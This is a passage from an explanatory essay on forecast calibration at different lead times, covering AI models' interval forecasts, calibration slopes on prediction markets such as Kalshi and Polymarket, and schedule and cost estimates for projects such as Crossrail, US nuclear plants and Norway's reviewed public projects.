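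The models adjusted their intervals to the difficulty of the question, but not enough. Coverage was about 86% when a model searched once before answering and 65% when it searched five times, probably because models search more when a question is hard. Most models had coverage above 80% for answers between 1 and 10, but most were below 65% for answers above 100,000. Models also gave wider intervals where their errors were larger. However, Qin and Andriushchenko divided both the widths and the errors by the true answer, which can create this pattern by itself because a small true answer makes both figures large.

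Three models gave wider intervals when the target coverage rose from 80% to 90% and then to 95%, but the gap between their coverage and the target grew each time. Stating a target did help, as GPT-5.4's coverage was only 68% when the instructions asked for an interval without giving a probability. Some models gave intervals that were wide but in the wrong place. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 covered 68% of the answers despite fairly wide intervals, so widening them further would be an inefficient fix.

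None of this shows whether AI models narrow their intervals at the right rate. Qin and Andriushchenko do not report coverage or width by lead time, and each model forecast from a fixed collection of articles, with no chance to update as news came in. They suggest adding live updates. Researchers could also give a model the same question several times, each time with news up to a later date and no memory of its earlier answers. This would separate how the model's uncertainty responds to new evidence from any tendency to stick to its previous forecasts. The same test wouldn't work on a single person, because people can't forget their earlier forecasts on request.

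## Prediction markets: how well prices are calibrated at each lead time

Forecasting tournaments ask people for a probability, whereas in a prediction market the probability comes from the price at which people trade. A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a contract on a candidate winning an election costs 62 cents, anyone who thinks the chance is above 62% expects to profit by buying it, and anyone who thinks it is lower expects to profit by selling. Journalists and researchers therefore usually read the price as a 62% probability. Because the price can change with every trade, each contract produces a long series of fixed-event forecasts that runs until shortly before the outcome.

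Most of the recent evidence comes from two exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket. A US federal agency regulates Kalshi, while Polymarket runs on a blockchain and lets people trade under pseudonyms.

### How researchers estimate a calibration slope

The calibration slope measures whether prices are too close to 50% or too far from it. To estimate it, researchers convert each price to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A price of 50 cents has log-odds of 0, 70 cents has 0.85 and 30 cents has −0.85. They then take all the trades made at a similar lead time and fit this equation to the outcomes:

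log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the price

The fitted values of a and b are the ones that make the actual outcomes most probable. The slope is b, and a measures any general tendency to overprice or underprice "yes". If a is 0 and b is 1, events happen as often as their prices imply.

With a slope of 1.32, a price of 70 cents corresponds to log-odds of 0.85 × 1.32 = 1.12, or a probability of about 75%. A price of 30 cents corresponds to 25%, and 50 cents to 50%. A slope above 1 therefore indicates underconfidence, with favourites too cheap and longshots too expensive. An error ratio below 1 also indicates underconfidence. A price of 70 cents has a stated variance of 0.21, and if such events happen 75% of the time, the average squared error is 0.19, for a ratio of 0.90.

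### Slopes by lead time and subject

*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) estimated slopes from 292 million trades in 327,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, up to the end of 2025. Le sorted the Kalshi trades into 216 groups by subject, lead time and trade size, and estimated a slope for each. The average slope was 0.99 for trades made in the last hour before a contract closed and 1.32 for trades made more than a month before.

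On average, then, Kalshi's prices imply too much uncertainty far ahead and about the right amount at the end. This is David's pattern from the invented example, and the opposite of the economists' pattern for growth. The average conceals large differences between subjects:

| Slope on Kalshi | Last hour | 3–6 hours | 12–24 hours | 2–7 days | 1 week to 1 month | Over a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
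| Politics | 1.34 | 1.32 | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Crypto | 0.99 | 1.07 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

The average for the last hour is close to 1 partly because opposite errors cancel. In that hour, a price of 70 cents corresponds to a probability of about 64% for a weather contract and 76% for a political one.

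Lead time accounts for 30% of the variance in slopes among the 216 groups, trade size for 17%, and subject for 15%. Another 26% comes from differences between subjects in how the slope changes with lead time. These percentages describe variation in the slopes, not errors in prices, and they are based on weighting every group equally. When Le gave more weight to groups with precisely estimated slopes, lead time's share rose to 74%.

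Political markets are the large exception. A political contract priced at 70 cents a few days before it closes corresponds to a probability of about 83%, and the calibration slope is still around 1.5 a day before closing. Sports prices are nearly calibrated from about a week before closing.

Many political contracts depend on the same few elections, so a run of wins by favourites could make contracts on favourites look underpriced. But an older exchange, Intrade, had the same bias. In *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, Page and Clemen (2013) studied 1,787 Intrade markets that opened between 2002 and 2007 and lasted about a month or more. Political contracts at 80 cents paid out 93% of the time (a slope of about 1.8), and those at 20 cents paid out 11% of the time (a slope of about 1.5). Contracts on other subjects were only slightly miscalibrated.

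### Do other studies agree?

Le's results for Polymarket are less clear than those for Kalshi. More than a month ahead, the Polymarket slopes were 1.32 for sports, 1.06 for crypto and 1.09 for politics, all well below the Kalshi figures. The political slope peaked at 1.98 between two and seven days ahead, which Le attributes to contracts on the 2024 US election. Le's timestamps for Polymarket are off by about three hours, so they can't be used to judge calibration in the final hours.

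*The Price is (Almost) Right* (2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, covers 188,509 Polymarket markets from November 2022 to December 2025. It finds an overall slope of 1.11, meaning that a price of 70 cents corresponds to a 72% chance, and a bias that gets worse at longer lead times. The thesis uses daily prices, while Le's slopes give the most weight to the most heavily traded contracts, which might explain why the lead-time patterns differ. Many contracts depend on the same event, and after the thesis corrects its error estimates for this, the overall bias is still statistically significant, but the results for two ranges of lead time no longer are.

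The thesis also ranks politics as Polymarket's most accurate subject and sports as its least accurate, relative to a simple benchmark. This doesn't contradict Le, because prices of 80 cents for most winners and 20 cents for most losers would be very informative even if the favourites should have cost 90 cents.

Kalshi's own researchers published a study in August 2026. *Kalshi banks on its predictions' accuracy* (Hoffman, 2026) says it covers 2.3 million bets since the exchange opened in 2021. The average squared error, known as the Brier score, was about 0.09 three months before a market closed and 0.02 just before. *Event contract data used as probability gauge, Kalshi study finds* (Srinivasan, 2026), apparently reporting on the same study, puts the number of resolved markets at 2.24 million and says that prices behave more like probabilities as events approach.

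This agrees with Le's slopes, but the Brier scores alone would not establish it, because scores usually improve as an event approaches even if every price is right.

Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion from about a million resolved questions on Polymarket, Kalshi, Metaculus and Manifold. Tabarrok (2026) reports in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* that they found events with a forecast of p% happened about p% of the time, with systematic errors in some important areas. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a slope of 1.11 moves a probability by at most about three percentage points. Pooling the questions also lets errors at different lead times and in different subjects cancel out. Well-calibrated prices can still be uninformative. In *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, Decker (2026) gives the example of a sports market that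 assigns every team a 50% chance.

In all the studies that break results down by lead time, prices are too close to 50% long before resolution, and this bias shrinks as the event approaches. Estimates of its size differ, but it seems to be larger on Kalshi than on Polymarket and much larger for politics than for other topics.

### Locked capital

Page and Clemen explain the bias by traders' wanting a return for tying up their money until a contract resolves. Suppose a contract costs 80 cents and traders want a 10% return. A buyer needs to believe that the chance of the event is above 88%. Someone betting against the event pays 20 cents, so he needs to believe that the chance of its not happening is above 22%, which means that the chance of the event is below 78%. Traders whose estimates lie between 78% and 88% stay out.

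Most of that range lies above the price, so the market usually loses more buyers than sellers and the price falls towards 50 cents. For a contract at 20 cents, the reverse happens and the price rises. Traders want a larger return for a longer wait, so the effect is stronger further from resolution. Consistent with this, Page and Clemen found a stronger bias on Intrade more than 100 days before resolution than closer to it, in both political and other markets.

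The effect of locking up traders' money is easiest to see when the outcome is hardly in doubt. For months in 2025, Polymarket traders could buy a contract for about 96 cents that would pay $1 if Jesus Christ did not return that year. The price makes more sense as a yield of about 4% on money locked up for most of the year than as a 4% chance of his return, which few traders can have believed.

Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, used Polymarket contracts priced at 90 cents or more to estimate how much of the bias comes from traders having to wait for their payout. The gap between payout and price grew by about 1.7 cents for every 100 days of lead time. They treated the highest prices at each lead time as the price of a guaranteed dollar paid after that delay. These prices implied annual returns of about 3% to 7%, depending on how they chose the highest prices.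 Adjusting every price for the delay removed 48–88% of the growth in the gap.

These percentages are probably too high. The method counts any doubt traders had about even the highest-priced contracts as a cost of waiting. Gebele and Matthes also left out contracts whose prices later reversed sharply. This removed some losing favourites and makes the rest look more underpriced, probably most of all at long lead times.

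Locked capital explains prices in the middle of the range much less convincingly. Someone who buys at 70 cents when the true chance is 75% expects to make about 7%, which is about 15% a year if the contract resolves in six months and 50% a year if it resolves in two. Traders would pass up that profit only if they wanted very high returns. Page and Clemen suggest that some do, because people who enjoy gambling, or are good at it, want their money free for the next bet. In their data, traders who discounted the future by 25% would have gained nothing from a simple strategy of buying contracts priced above 50 cents and selling those priced below.

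Even a high discount rate can't explain the miscalibration of political contracts on Kalshi. Their calibration slope is still 1.48 between 12 and 24 hours before closing, when traders lose almost nothing by waiting for payment.

The exchanges have also started paying interest on open positions to compensate traders for waiting. Kalshi began in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025, according to *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026). If locked capital were the main cause of the bias at long lead times, prices on Kalshi should be more accurate. Gebele and Matthes do find that near-certain contracts trade closer to $1 on Kalshi than on Polymarket. But in Le's data, which exclude prices below 5 cents and above 95 cents, the bias at long lead times is larger on Kalshi. The comparison is rough, since the exchanges differ in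 many other ways and some of Le's trades may predate the interest payments.

Maresca simulated markets in which the true probability was known and AI traders had the same information whether the contract resolved in four days or two years. The longer wait moved prices away from the truth by only 0.72 percentage points, whereas Page and Clemen's data suggest 4.7 to 10.9. Paying interest removed about 83% of the loss in accuracy and raised the share of their wealth that traders invested from 17% to 62%. AI traders may be more patient than people, and they have no urge to gamble. Even so, the small effect suggests much of the bias in real markets comes from something other than the cost of waiting.

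### Other explanations

Fees also discourage traders from correcting a price. But if the fee is the same an hour before the outcome as a year before, it can't by itself make the slope rise with lead time. Fees could explain why prices are somewhat too close to 50% at every lead time. If they do, the bias should change whenever an exchange changes its fees.

Longshot bias, long known from horse racing, is the tendency to pay too much for unlikely winners and too little for favourites. Gamblers may overestimate small chances or enjoy betting on a large prize. The bias can also arise among sensible traders who disagree and have limited budgets. At a price of 70 cents, $70 buys 100 contracts on the event, while $30 buys 100 contracts against it. If all traders have the same amount to spend, supply and demand balance at 70 cents only when 70% of them think the chance is above 70%, so the typical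 trader's estimate is higher than the price.

Even without a cost of waiting, this mechanism would produce slopes that rise with lead time if traders, like economists, disagree more about distant events. Le similarly suggests that in political markets, partisans on both sides place large bets that cancel out and hold the price near 50 cents. Consistent with this, large political trades on Kalshi had a slope of 1.74, compared with 1.19 for trades of a single contract. On Polymarket the difference was small and not statistically significant. Le's data don't identify traders, so they can't show whether the large bets came from partisans.

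Thin trading seems to matter less. Page and Clemen found no significant relationship between calibration and trading volume. Axios' *Kalshi prediction market data earns vote of confidence in Fed paper* (2026) describes a Centre for Economic Policy Research report that found longshot bias on Kalshi in markets with different trading volumes. Random pricing errors in thin markets would also tend to push the slope below 1, because some prices would be extreme by chance. Thin trading can bias prices towards 50% only if something holds them there, for example if a contract opens near 50 cents and nobody trades it.

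The mix of contracts also changes with lead time, which can mislead in the same way as pooling long and short tournament questions. Le found an example in politics, where the slope dips to 0.93 between one and three hours before closing. The dip comes from combining different kinds of contracts and doesn't mean that political traders suddenly become well calibrated. Contracts about the Trump administration, which have a moderate slope of 1.08, make up 63% of trades in that period. The rest range from strongly underconfident contracts on the Electoral College to a few on the Biden administration where favourites tended to lose.

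### How to separate the causes

Researchers can separate the cost of waiting for payment from uncertainty about the event by looking at contracts that are known to have won but haven't yet paid out. If such a contract trades below $1, the gap must come from the delay, fees or the risk that the exchange settles it wrongly.

Polymarket contracts also differ in how much money they lock up, which allows a natural comparison. In some markets with several candidates, a trader who has bet against two of them is certain to win at least one bet, so the exchange lets her convert the pair into $1 immediately and a bet on the remaining candidates. Gebele and Matthes found that near-certain contracts trade closer to $1 in these markets than in markets without conversion, and closer still when there are more candidates and therefore more money to release. This is good evidence that locked capital lowers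 prices, because the contracts trade on the same exchange. Estimating slopes for mid-range prices in both groups would show whether locked capital matters there too.

Interest payments provide another test. If waiting is the cause, the slope at long lead times should have fallen on each exchange after it began paying interest, while the slope in the last few days should have stayed the same. If the cause is longshot bias or partisan betting, neither slope should have changed much. When Maresca wrote in February 2026, too few long contracts had resolved since the payments began to run this test properly. The test would also need to compare similar contracts before and after the change, because a shift in the mix of contracts could look like an effect of interest.

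### Reacting too much to weak news and too little to strong news

A price can be right on average and still move too much or too little in response to news. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) argue that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. They gave 500 people a clue about a question with two equally likely answers, and told them how reliable the clue was. People moved their estimates too far from 50% when the clue was right less than 60% of the time, and not far enough when it was right more than two-thirds of the time.

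Augenblick and colleagues summarise the pattern as perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76, where strength is the log-odds that a clue is right. Under this formula, people who start at 50% overreact to a clue that is right 52% of the time, moving to about 53%, and underreact to one that is right 90% of the time, moving only to about 83%. They respond correctly to a clue that is right 64% of the time.

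News about an event usually gets stronger as the event approaches. Today's share prices are a weak guide to the stock market's level in three months but a strong guide to its level tomorrow. If traders make the same mistake as the people in the experiment, belief movement should be larger than the fall in uncertainty at long lead times and smaller at short ones.

Augenblick and colleagues studied more than 5 million sports bets on over 20,000 events, and more than 4 million daily prices of options on the S&P 500 share index. In both, probabilities moved more than uncertainty fell when the outcome was far off, but not when it was near. Option prices imply probabilities for the index's future value. Those probabilities swung back and forth for months, though uncertainty hardly fell until a few weeks before the options expired. In the last two weeks, the swings were no larger than the fall in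 uncertainty, and sometimes smaller.

The result near resolution is compatible with slopes above 1, because prices that are too close to 50% also produce too little movement. If a contract stays at 70 cents until the outcome and the true chance is 75%, expected movement is 0.19 while uncertainty falls by 0.21. This fits political contracts, where favourites are still underpriced on the last day, but not weather contracts, where traders price favourites too high in the final hours despite having strong evidence.

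At long lead times, a contract's price can overreact to weak news and still be too close to 50%, which would reconcile the two sets of results. Overreaction should make prices too extreme, with slopes below 1, but the slopes are mostly above 1. Suppose the right price is 80 cents for a month, and the actual price alternates daily between 68 and 76. The price is always too close to 50%, as a slope above 1 would imply. It also moves too much, since 30 changes of 8 cents produce a belief movement (the sum of squared changes) of 0.19 when nobody has learned anything. Locked capital or longshot bias, for example, could hold the price down while overreaction makes it swing.

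The conflict may also come from comparing different periods. In the sports data, "far from resolution" means early in an event, while Le's highest sports slope is for trades made more than a month ahead. Calculating slopes and belief movement for the same contracts at the same lead times would show whether traders make both errors at once.

### Markets that give a whole distribution

A single yes/no contract has no interval, but a set of contracts on the same number does. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, note that markets can be designed to reveal the uncertainty around an expectation as well as the expectation itself. Kalshi has contracts of this kind on US inflation and jobs figures. Suppose traders set these invented prices a month before a jobs report:

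| Jobs added | Above 0 | Above 50,000 | Above 100,000 | Above 150,000 | Above 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price (cents) | 92 | 75 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| Probability at a slope of 1.20 | 95% | 79% | 38% | 8% | 2% |

The chance that the number of new jobs falls between two neighbouring thresholds is the difference between their prices, so the market gives a 35% chance of between 50,000 and 100,000 new jobs. Interpolating between the thresholds gives an 80% interval of about 6,000 to 163,000.

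The bias towards 50% makes this interval too wide, because it raises the price of unlikely outcomes at both ends. The last row of the table corrects the prices with Le's slope for finance contracts more than a month ahead, which narrows the 80% interval by 16%, to about 15,000 to 147,000. Le's finance slopes are close to 1 for most of the final week, so the prices would not need this correction by then. If the slopes apply to jobs contracts, the intervals start too wide and shrink to about the right width. The slopes may not apply, because Le's finance category also includes contracts on share indices and interest rates.

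In *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026) compare Kalshi's economic forecasts with surveys and with forecasts from other financial markets. They conclude that Kalshi is a valuable benchmark, partly because it gives a full distribution that traders update continuously, while the New York Fed's survey of bond dealers comes out every six weeks.

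Much of Kalshi's advantage in accuracy comes from a single Federal Reserve decision. Fortune (2026) reports, citing Katz, that before the Fed's September 2024 meeting, Kalshi's traders leaned towards a cut of half a percentage point while other forecasters were divided. The Fed cut by half a point, the only time in the period studied that the other forecasters were wrong. One meeting is very little evidence that Kalshi's best guess is generally better, and even less evidence about whether the width of its distribution is right.

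The test suggested earlier for Metaculus' numeric questions would also work here, using the 80% interval for each monthly release at, say, 30 days, seven days and one day before it. The intervals should narrow in steps as related figures, such as weekly unemployment claims, come out, and some uncertainty should remain until the release. Five years of monthly reports would give 60 outcomes for each indicator, enough to measure coverage to within about five percentage points. That would be enough to detect intervals that are far too wide a month ahead, but probably not intervals that are 16% too wide, since their coverage would be only about 86% instead of 80%.

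## Projects: completion estimates and premature narrowing

A railway opens when people finish building it, not on a date known in advance like a jobs report, so its completion date is uncertain in the same way as the date of an eruption. But a project team can usually see how much of the work it has done, while people watching a volcano have no such measure of progress. As less work remains, the hazard rate should rise, as in the search for the wreck, and the interval around the completion date should narrow. Teams go wrong when they narrow it because months have passed or because they have written a more detailed plan, without having learned how far off their estimates tend to be.

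### The cone of uncertainty

The cone of uncertainty is a diagram, well known among software managers, of how fast the range of an estimate should shrink. The engineer Barry Boehm drew it in a 1981 textbook, and the writer and consultant Steve McConnell made it famous under that name in 1996. According to *The Cone of Uncertainty*, published by McConnell's company, Construx, estimates made when a project is only an idea can be four times too high or four times too low, so a job estimated at 12 months might take anything from three months to four years. By the time the team has designed the user interface, about 30% of the way through the calendar, the range can be down to about 25% either way.

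Boehm explained in a footnote, quoted in a book chapter also called *The Cone of Uncertainty*, that these ranges were "determined subjectively" and meant as 80% limits. Later writers missed the footnote. In 1990 the researcher Luiz Laranjeira described the ranges as empirically validated, citing the same section of Boehm's book, and McConnell then cited Laranjeira's paper as research on the accuracy of estimates. Construx still says the cone shows the error found in skilled people's estimates.

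An expert's judgement could still be right. But the cone is symmetrical, which implies that a project is as likely to finish in half the estimated time as to take twice as long, and few people who have worked on large projects would agree. McConnell's defence also makes the cone hard to test. Construx calls the cone the best accuracy anyone can achieve, and says that on a badly run project it becomes a cloud that lasts until the end. Any failure of estimates to improve can therefore be blamed on how the project was run.

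Construx does make one claim that fits the law of total variance, which is that the range narrows only when the team makes decisions that remove possibilities, such as what the product will not do. Spending another week on the estimate doesn't narrow it, and reversing those decisions widens it again.

### Relative and absolute narrowing

A project can appear to follow the cone even if its managers never get better at estimating. Suppose a manager expects a project to take ten months, the work goes exactly to plan, and her 80% interval for the time left always runs from half to twice her best guess.

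| Months gone | Best guess of months left | 80% interval for months left | Width | Whole project, as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 to 20 | 15 | 0.5 to 2.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 to 10 | 7.5 | 0.75 to 1.5 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 to 4 | 3 | 0.9 to 1.2 |
| 9.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.98 to 1.05 |

The interval shrinks from 15 months to three over the first eight months, but not relative to the time remaining, which the manager is still unsure of by a factor of two. The last column looks like a cone only because the elapsed months, which are known, make up a growing share of the total.

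So a range that spans fewer months than before is no evidence that a team has learned anything about its own accuracy. If errors stay at a factor of two, the manager in the table is narrowing her ranges at the right rate, because her error ratio is about the same at every stage. She would be narrowing them prematurely if she reduced the factor itself, for example by giving a range of 1.5 to 2.5 months when two months seem to be left.

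### The Landmark projects

In *Schedule estimation and uncertainty surrounding the cone of uncertainty*, Little (2006) checked the cone against records from Landmark Graphics, a software company in Houston. The ratio of actual to estimated duration had a lognormal distribution, so its logarithm followed a bell curve. The range of this ratio stayed nearly the same throughout a project, contrary to the usual reading of the cone.

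This can't be true of a project's total duration, because an estimate of the total can't be smaller than the work already done. Shape of Code's *Multiple estimates for the same project* makes this point in a reanalysis of 882 estimates from 121 Landmark projects. Halfway through a project, the actual figure can be at most twice the estimate, and at 80% at most 1.25 times. This ceiling formed the top of the "cone" when Shape of Code plotted the ratio of actual to estimate against progress. The ceiling's slope comes from arithmetic, so it would appear even if managers learned nothing. A range of errors that stays the same until late in a project must therefore describe the time still to go, as in the invented table.

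No such limit applies to estimates that are too high. But Shape of Code suggests that managers who think they have asked for too much time have a reason to keep the excess, in case something goes wrong later.

These records cover only completed projects. Companies probably cancel many of the projects that are going worst, so errors at Landmark would look larger if cancelled projects were included. A manager halfway through a project doesn't know whether it will survive, so her interval for the completion date should allow for the chance that it never finishes. The evidence also comes from one company, and the 882 estimates are far from independent because there are about seven per project.

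Under the lognormal distribution, elapsed time alone also does little to narrow a manager's interval. Suppose the manager who expected ten months, with an 80% interval of five to 20, knows after eight months only that the project isn't finished. By Bayes' rule, her median for the time left should be 4.7 months, with an 80% interval of 0.8 to 14.6. That interval is 13.8 months wide, only slightly narrower than the original 15. To justify the table's range of one to four months, she needs good evidence that four-fifths of the work is done.

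### Nuclear plants

The US nuclear industry has better records of how estimates change, because power companies had to report regularly to the government during construction. The Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* (1986) covers 75 reactors begun between 1966 and 1977. The table gives the average construction time, in months, that companies expected at each stage of completion. It leaves out the reactors begun after 1973, because a few of those were still unfinished.

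| Construction began | At the start | 25% complete | 50% complete | 75% complete | 90% complete | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 52 | 56 | 65 | 76 | 82 | 91 |
| 1968–69 | 55 | 63 | 72 | 83 | 91 | 107 |
| 1970–71 | 59 | 77 | 92 | 97 | 110 | 132 |
| 1972–73 | 65 | 87 | 96 | 107 | 115 | 131 |

The average estimate rose at every stage in every group, and it was still too low when the plants were 90% complete. For the 1970–71 group, the actual time was 2.2 times the first estimate and 1.2 times the last one, but this improvement looks smaller when judged by the time left. When these plants were 90% complete, the companies expected them to take 110 months in total, so at most 110 months could have passed. The last tenth of the work therefore took at least 22 months, a sixth of the whole construction time.

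The Energy Information Administration does not report how many months had passed at each stage. If more than 92 months, or 70% of the total, had passed at 90% complete, the companies underestimated the remaining time by a larger factor at that stage than on the day they started. If 100 months had passed, for example, they expected ten more and needed 32.

Repeated postponement can be right for a single event, but these figures are averages over all the completed plants in each group, so early and late finishes should have cancelled out. The plants may have shared bad luck, since regulators changed the safety rules during construction and many companies had to redo finished work. The 75 reactors are therefore not 75 independent tests. The sample also leaves out reactors that were not due to operate by the end of 1986, and including them would have made the record worse.

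### Weapons programmes

In *An Analysis of Weapon System Cost Growth*, Drezner, Jarvaise and colleagues (1993) studied costs instead of dates, using official reports on 197 major US weapon systems. After adjusting for inflation and changes in the number of weapons ordered, and giving expensive programmes more weight, they found that costs had risen by an average of 14% above estimates made in the planning stage, 20% above those made when full development began and 2% above those made when production began.

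Estimates made at the start of production were nearly right on average. The spread of errors around that average did not shrink significantly, though programme managers knew much more by then. A manager who narrowed her range at each milestone just because the design was firmer would have become overconfident.

Part of the apparent fall in the average error may not be real. Many of the programmes were still running, and costs tended to rise by about 2% for every year since full development began. Estimates made at the start of production had had less time to go wrong. The three averages also come from partly different sets of programmes. Younossi, Arena and colleagues (2007), in *Is Weapon System Cost Growth Increasing?*, found no significant improvement in the growth of development costs over three decades, so the Pentagon's experience also gave managers little reason to narrow their ranges.

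The Landmark, nuclear and weapons records contain single estimates without ranges, so they show how the actual error changed but not how uncertain the estimators thought they were. Anyone who assumed, as the cone suggests, that late estimates were much more reliable than early ones would have narrowed their ranges too soon, but the records can't show how many people did.

### Crossrail

Crossrail Ltd, the company in charge of building the railway under central London now called the Elizabeth line, did announce ranges for when the central section would open. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, lists them in its report *Crossrail* (2021). The section opened on 24 May 2022, without one of its stations. In the table, the expected time left runs to the middle of each range.

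| Announced | Expected opening | Expected time left | Actual time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | December 2018 | 8 years | 12 years |
| August 2018 | Autumn 2019 | 14 months | 45 months |
| December 2018 | No date given | – | 41 months |
| April 2019 | October 2020 to March 2021 | 20 months | 37 months |
| August 2020 | January to June 2022 | 19 months | 21 months |

The company's estimate was worst, in relative terms, shortly before the railway was supposed to open. In July 2018 the official opening date was still December, five months away, but the railway took another 46 months to open. The actual wait was nine times the estimate, up from 1.5 times in 2010. The managers had missed one milestone after another, but they responded by compressing the schedule.

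Crossrail's new management team arrived in November 2018 and the following April announced a six-month opening window ending in March 2021. The railway opened 14 months after the window ended. In the National Audit Office's chart of the 2019 plans, ranges run from the date the line would open if nothing went wrong to the middle estimate. If the announced window was one of these ranges, Crossrail Ltd's own modelling gave an even chance that the line would open after March 2021, though few passengers would have understood the announcement that way.

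The budget also left too little room for error. In May 2019 the expected cost was about £17 billion, with £600 million in reserve for risks. Two years later the expected cost was £18.9 billion, an increase of more than three times the reserve.

The cost forecast exceeded the new budget in July 2019, soon after the April announcement. Throughout 2019 and early 2020, contractors met only about 30% of their milestones, but the company kept planning as if they would work faster. The pandemic stopped construction for about nine weeks and slowed it afterwards. Crossrail Ltd attributes only 15% of its cost increase between April 2019 and March 2021 to the pandemic.

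By August 2020, 16 months after the earlier window, the expected opening was hardly any closer. The new window was also six months wide, but Crossrail Ltd now gave itself an 80% chance of opening by the later end, so it was stating less uncertainty than in 2019 about a wait of almost the same length. Its greater confidence had better support, because contractors met about 90% of their milestones between September 2020 and April 2021. In May 2021, with about a year left, the company still gave a window of January to June 2022, with April as its middle estimate. The line opened inside that window, a few weeks after the middle estimate. One success doesn't prove that the width was right, but the milestones let the company check its estimates before the railway opened.

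### Why ranges narrow too soon

A detailed plan can make a team feel that it knows more than it does. Crossrail's new managers based their April 2019 window on a plan with about 300 activities, which they had put together in three months. By August they had a schedule with more than 10,000, but the added detail did not correct two mistaken assumptions. The National Audit Office found that, for both plans, the managers had assumed that they had identified all the work and that the stations and other structures were closer to completion than they were. They had to replace the August schedule a year later.

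Adding up task estimates can also make a project's interval too narrow if the calculation treats their errors as independent. Suppose a schedule consists of 300 equally long tasks, one after another, and each task's duration has a standard deviation of 50%. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, so the standard deviation for the whole project is 50% divided by √300, or about 3%. Dividing the same project into 10,000 such tasks lowers the figure to 0.5%. But real errors often share a cause. If low productivity makes every task take 20% longer, the project takes 20% longer however many tasks are on the list.

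Missing tasks do more damage, because finding one can only add work. Crossrail has about 500,000 separate assets, from fire safety systems to platform doors, and the company needed 200,000 documents to show that they worked safely together. Before 2019 its managers tracked construction but not paperwork, so stations looked almost complete when they were not. Inspections then found faulty fire doors, wiring that no longer met the regulations and work that nobody had done. Crossrail Ltd attributes only 10% of its cost increase to newly identified work needed to meet the sponsors' requirements. But it attributes 62% to schedule changes, and some of those delays must have come from the same discoveries.

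GAO's *Schedule Uncertainty and Risk*, guidance from the US government's auditors, advises managers to allow for these "unknown unknowns" as well as the risks they can name. The nuclear companies seem not to have done so. The Energy Information Administration found that when construction took 1% longer, real costs were about 1.2% higher, probably because long projects have more design changes, new rules and rework. But at the start of construction, the companies that expected to take longer did not expect to pay more. They had apparently left these problems out of their estimates, though they could not have foreseen some of the new rules.

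Announcing a date also turns it partly into a target. Crossrail's new managers felt no pressure from the project's sponsors to name a date in April 2019, but wanted one to motivate the contractors. A target can motivate people even if they have little chance of meeting it, so it makes a poor best guess of when the work will finish. It is also awkward to withdraw. Public Finance's *NAO slams Crossrail chiefs for lack of planning* (2019) quotes the auditors' finding that the programme became "dominated by a fixed completion date". Construx advises software companies not to commit themselves until about 30% of the way through a project, because a promise based on the first idea could be wrong by a factor of two to four.

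It is harder to show that managers keep narrow ranges because they want to look in control. Shape of Code argues that news of a delay makes managers look bad, so they put off rescheduling as long as they can. At Landmark, managers reported every week but changed their estimates only about eight times in a project. That fits the argument, but the company updated an estimate only when the core team agreed on a new one, which would also make changes less frequent. Drezner and colleagues tested many possible causes of rising weapons costs, but none explained much of the variation on its own. They suspected that incentives mattered but had not yet examined them fully. Crossrail is better evidence, because its managers kept their December 2018 target while they were missing milestones. Even there, outsiders can't easily tell whether people hid their doubts or never had them.

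These causes need different remedies. A team that has left out tasks needs a wider range and a later best guess. If managers know that a date is unrealistic but can't say so, their private ranges may be good, and they need someone outside the project to ask for those ranges.

### Norway's cost reviews

Since 2000, the Norwegian government has had outside reviewers check the cost of its largest public projects. Under *The state project model*, they examine each project twice. They review the choice of concept before the government decides what to build. Later, they review the management plan and cost estimate before parliament approves the budget. The budget is normally based on the P85, the amount the project has an 85% chance of not exceeding. Officials also use the P50, the amount the final cost is equally likely to exceed or fall below.

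*Evaluation of Probabilistic Project Cost Estimates* (2021) examined 69 large projects. The P50 estimates were quite accurate, with no general bias high or low, and the intervals were reasonably well calibrated. In an earlier report, SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, found that about 80% of projects stayed within the budget that parliament had approved.

The 80% figure is close to the 85% one might expect. With 69 independent projects, chance would typically move the figure by about four percentage points. The rules should also produce a slight shortfall, because officials subtract a list of possible savings from the P85 before they set the budget. SINTEF considered 80% very good compared with what one might have expected before the reviews, and thought the reviews had helped. Without a comparison group, though, it is hard to separate the effect of the reviews from that of better estimating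 methods or more generous budgets.

Good coverage is easier to achieve for project costs than for the weather because people can influence what a project costs. A manager who is about to exceed the budget can cut part of the project, and one with money left over may find a use for it. Both would bring the final cost closer to the estimate without anyone having forecast better.

More seriously, the widths of the reviewers' intervals did not help to identify which projects had more uncertain costs, although the intervals were about right across all the projects. A minister deciding how much to hold in reserve for a difficult tunnel would have learned nothing from the width of its interval. The hurricane circles have a similar weakness.

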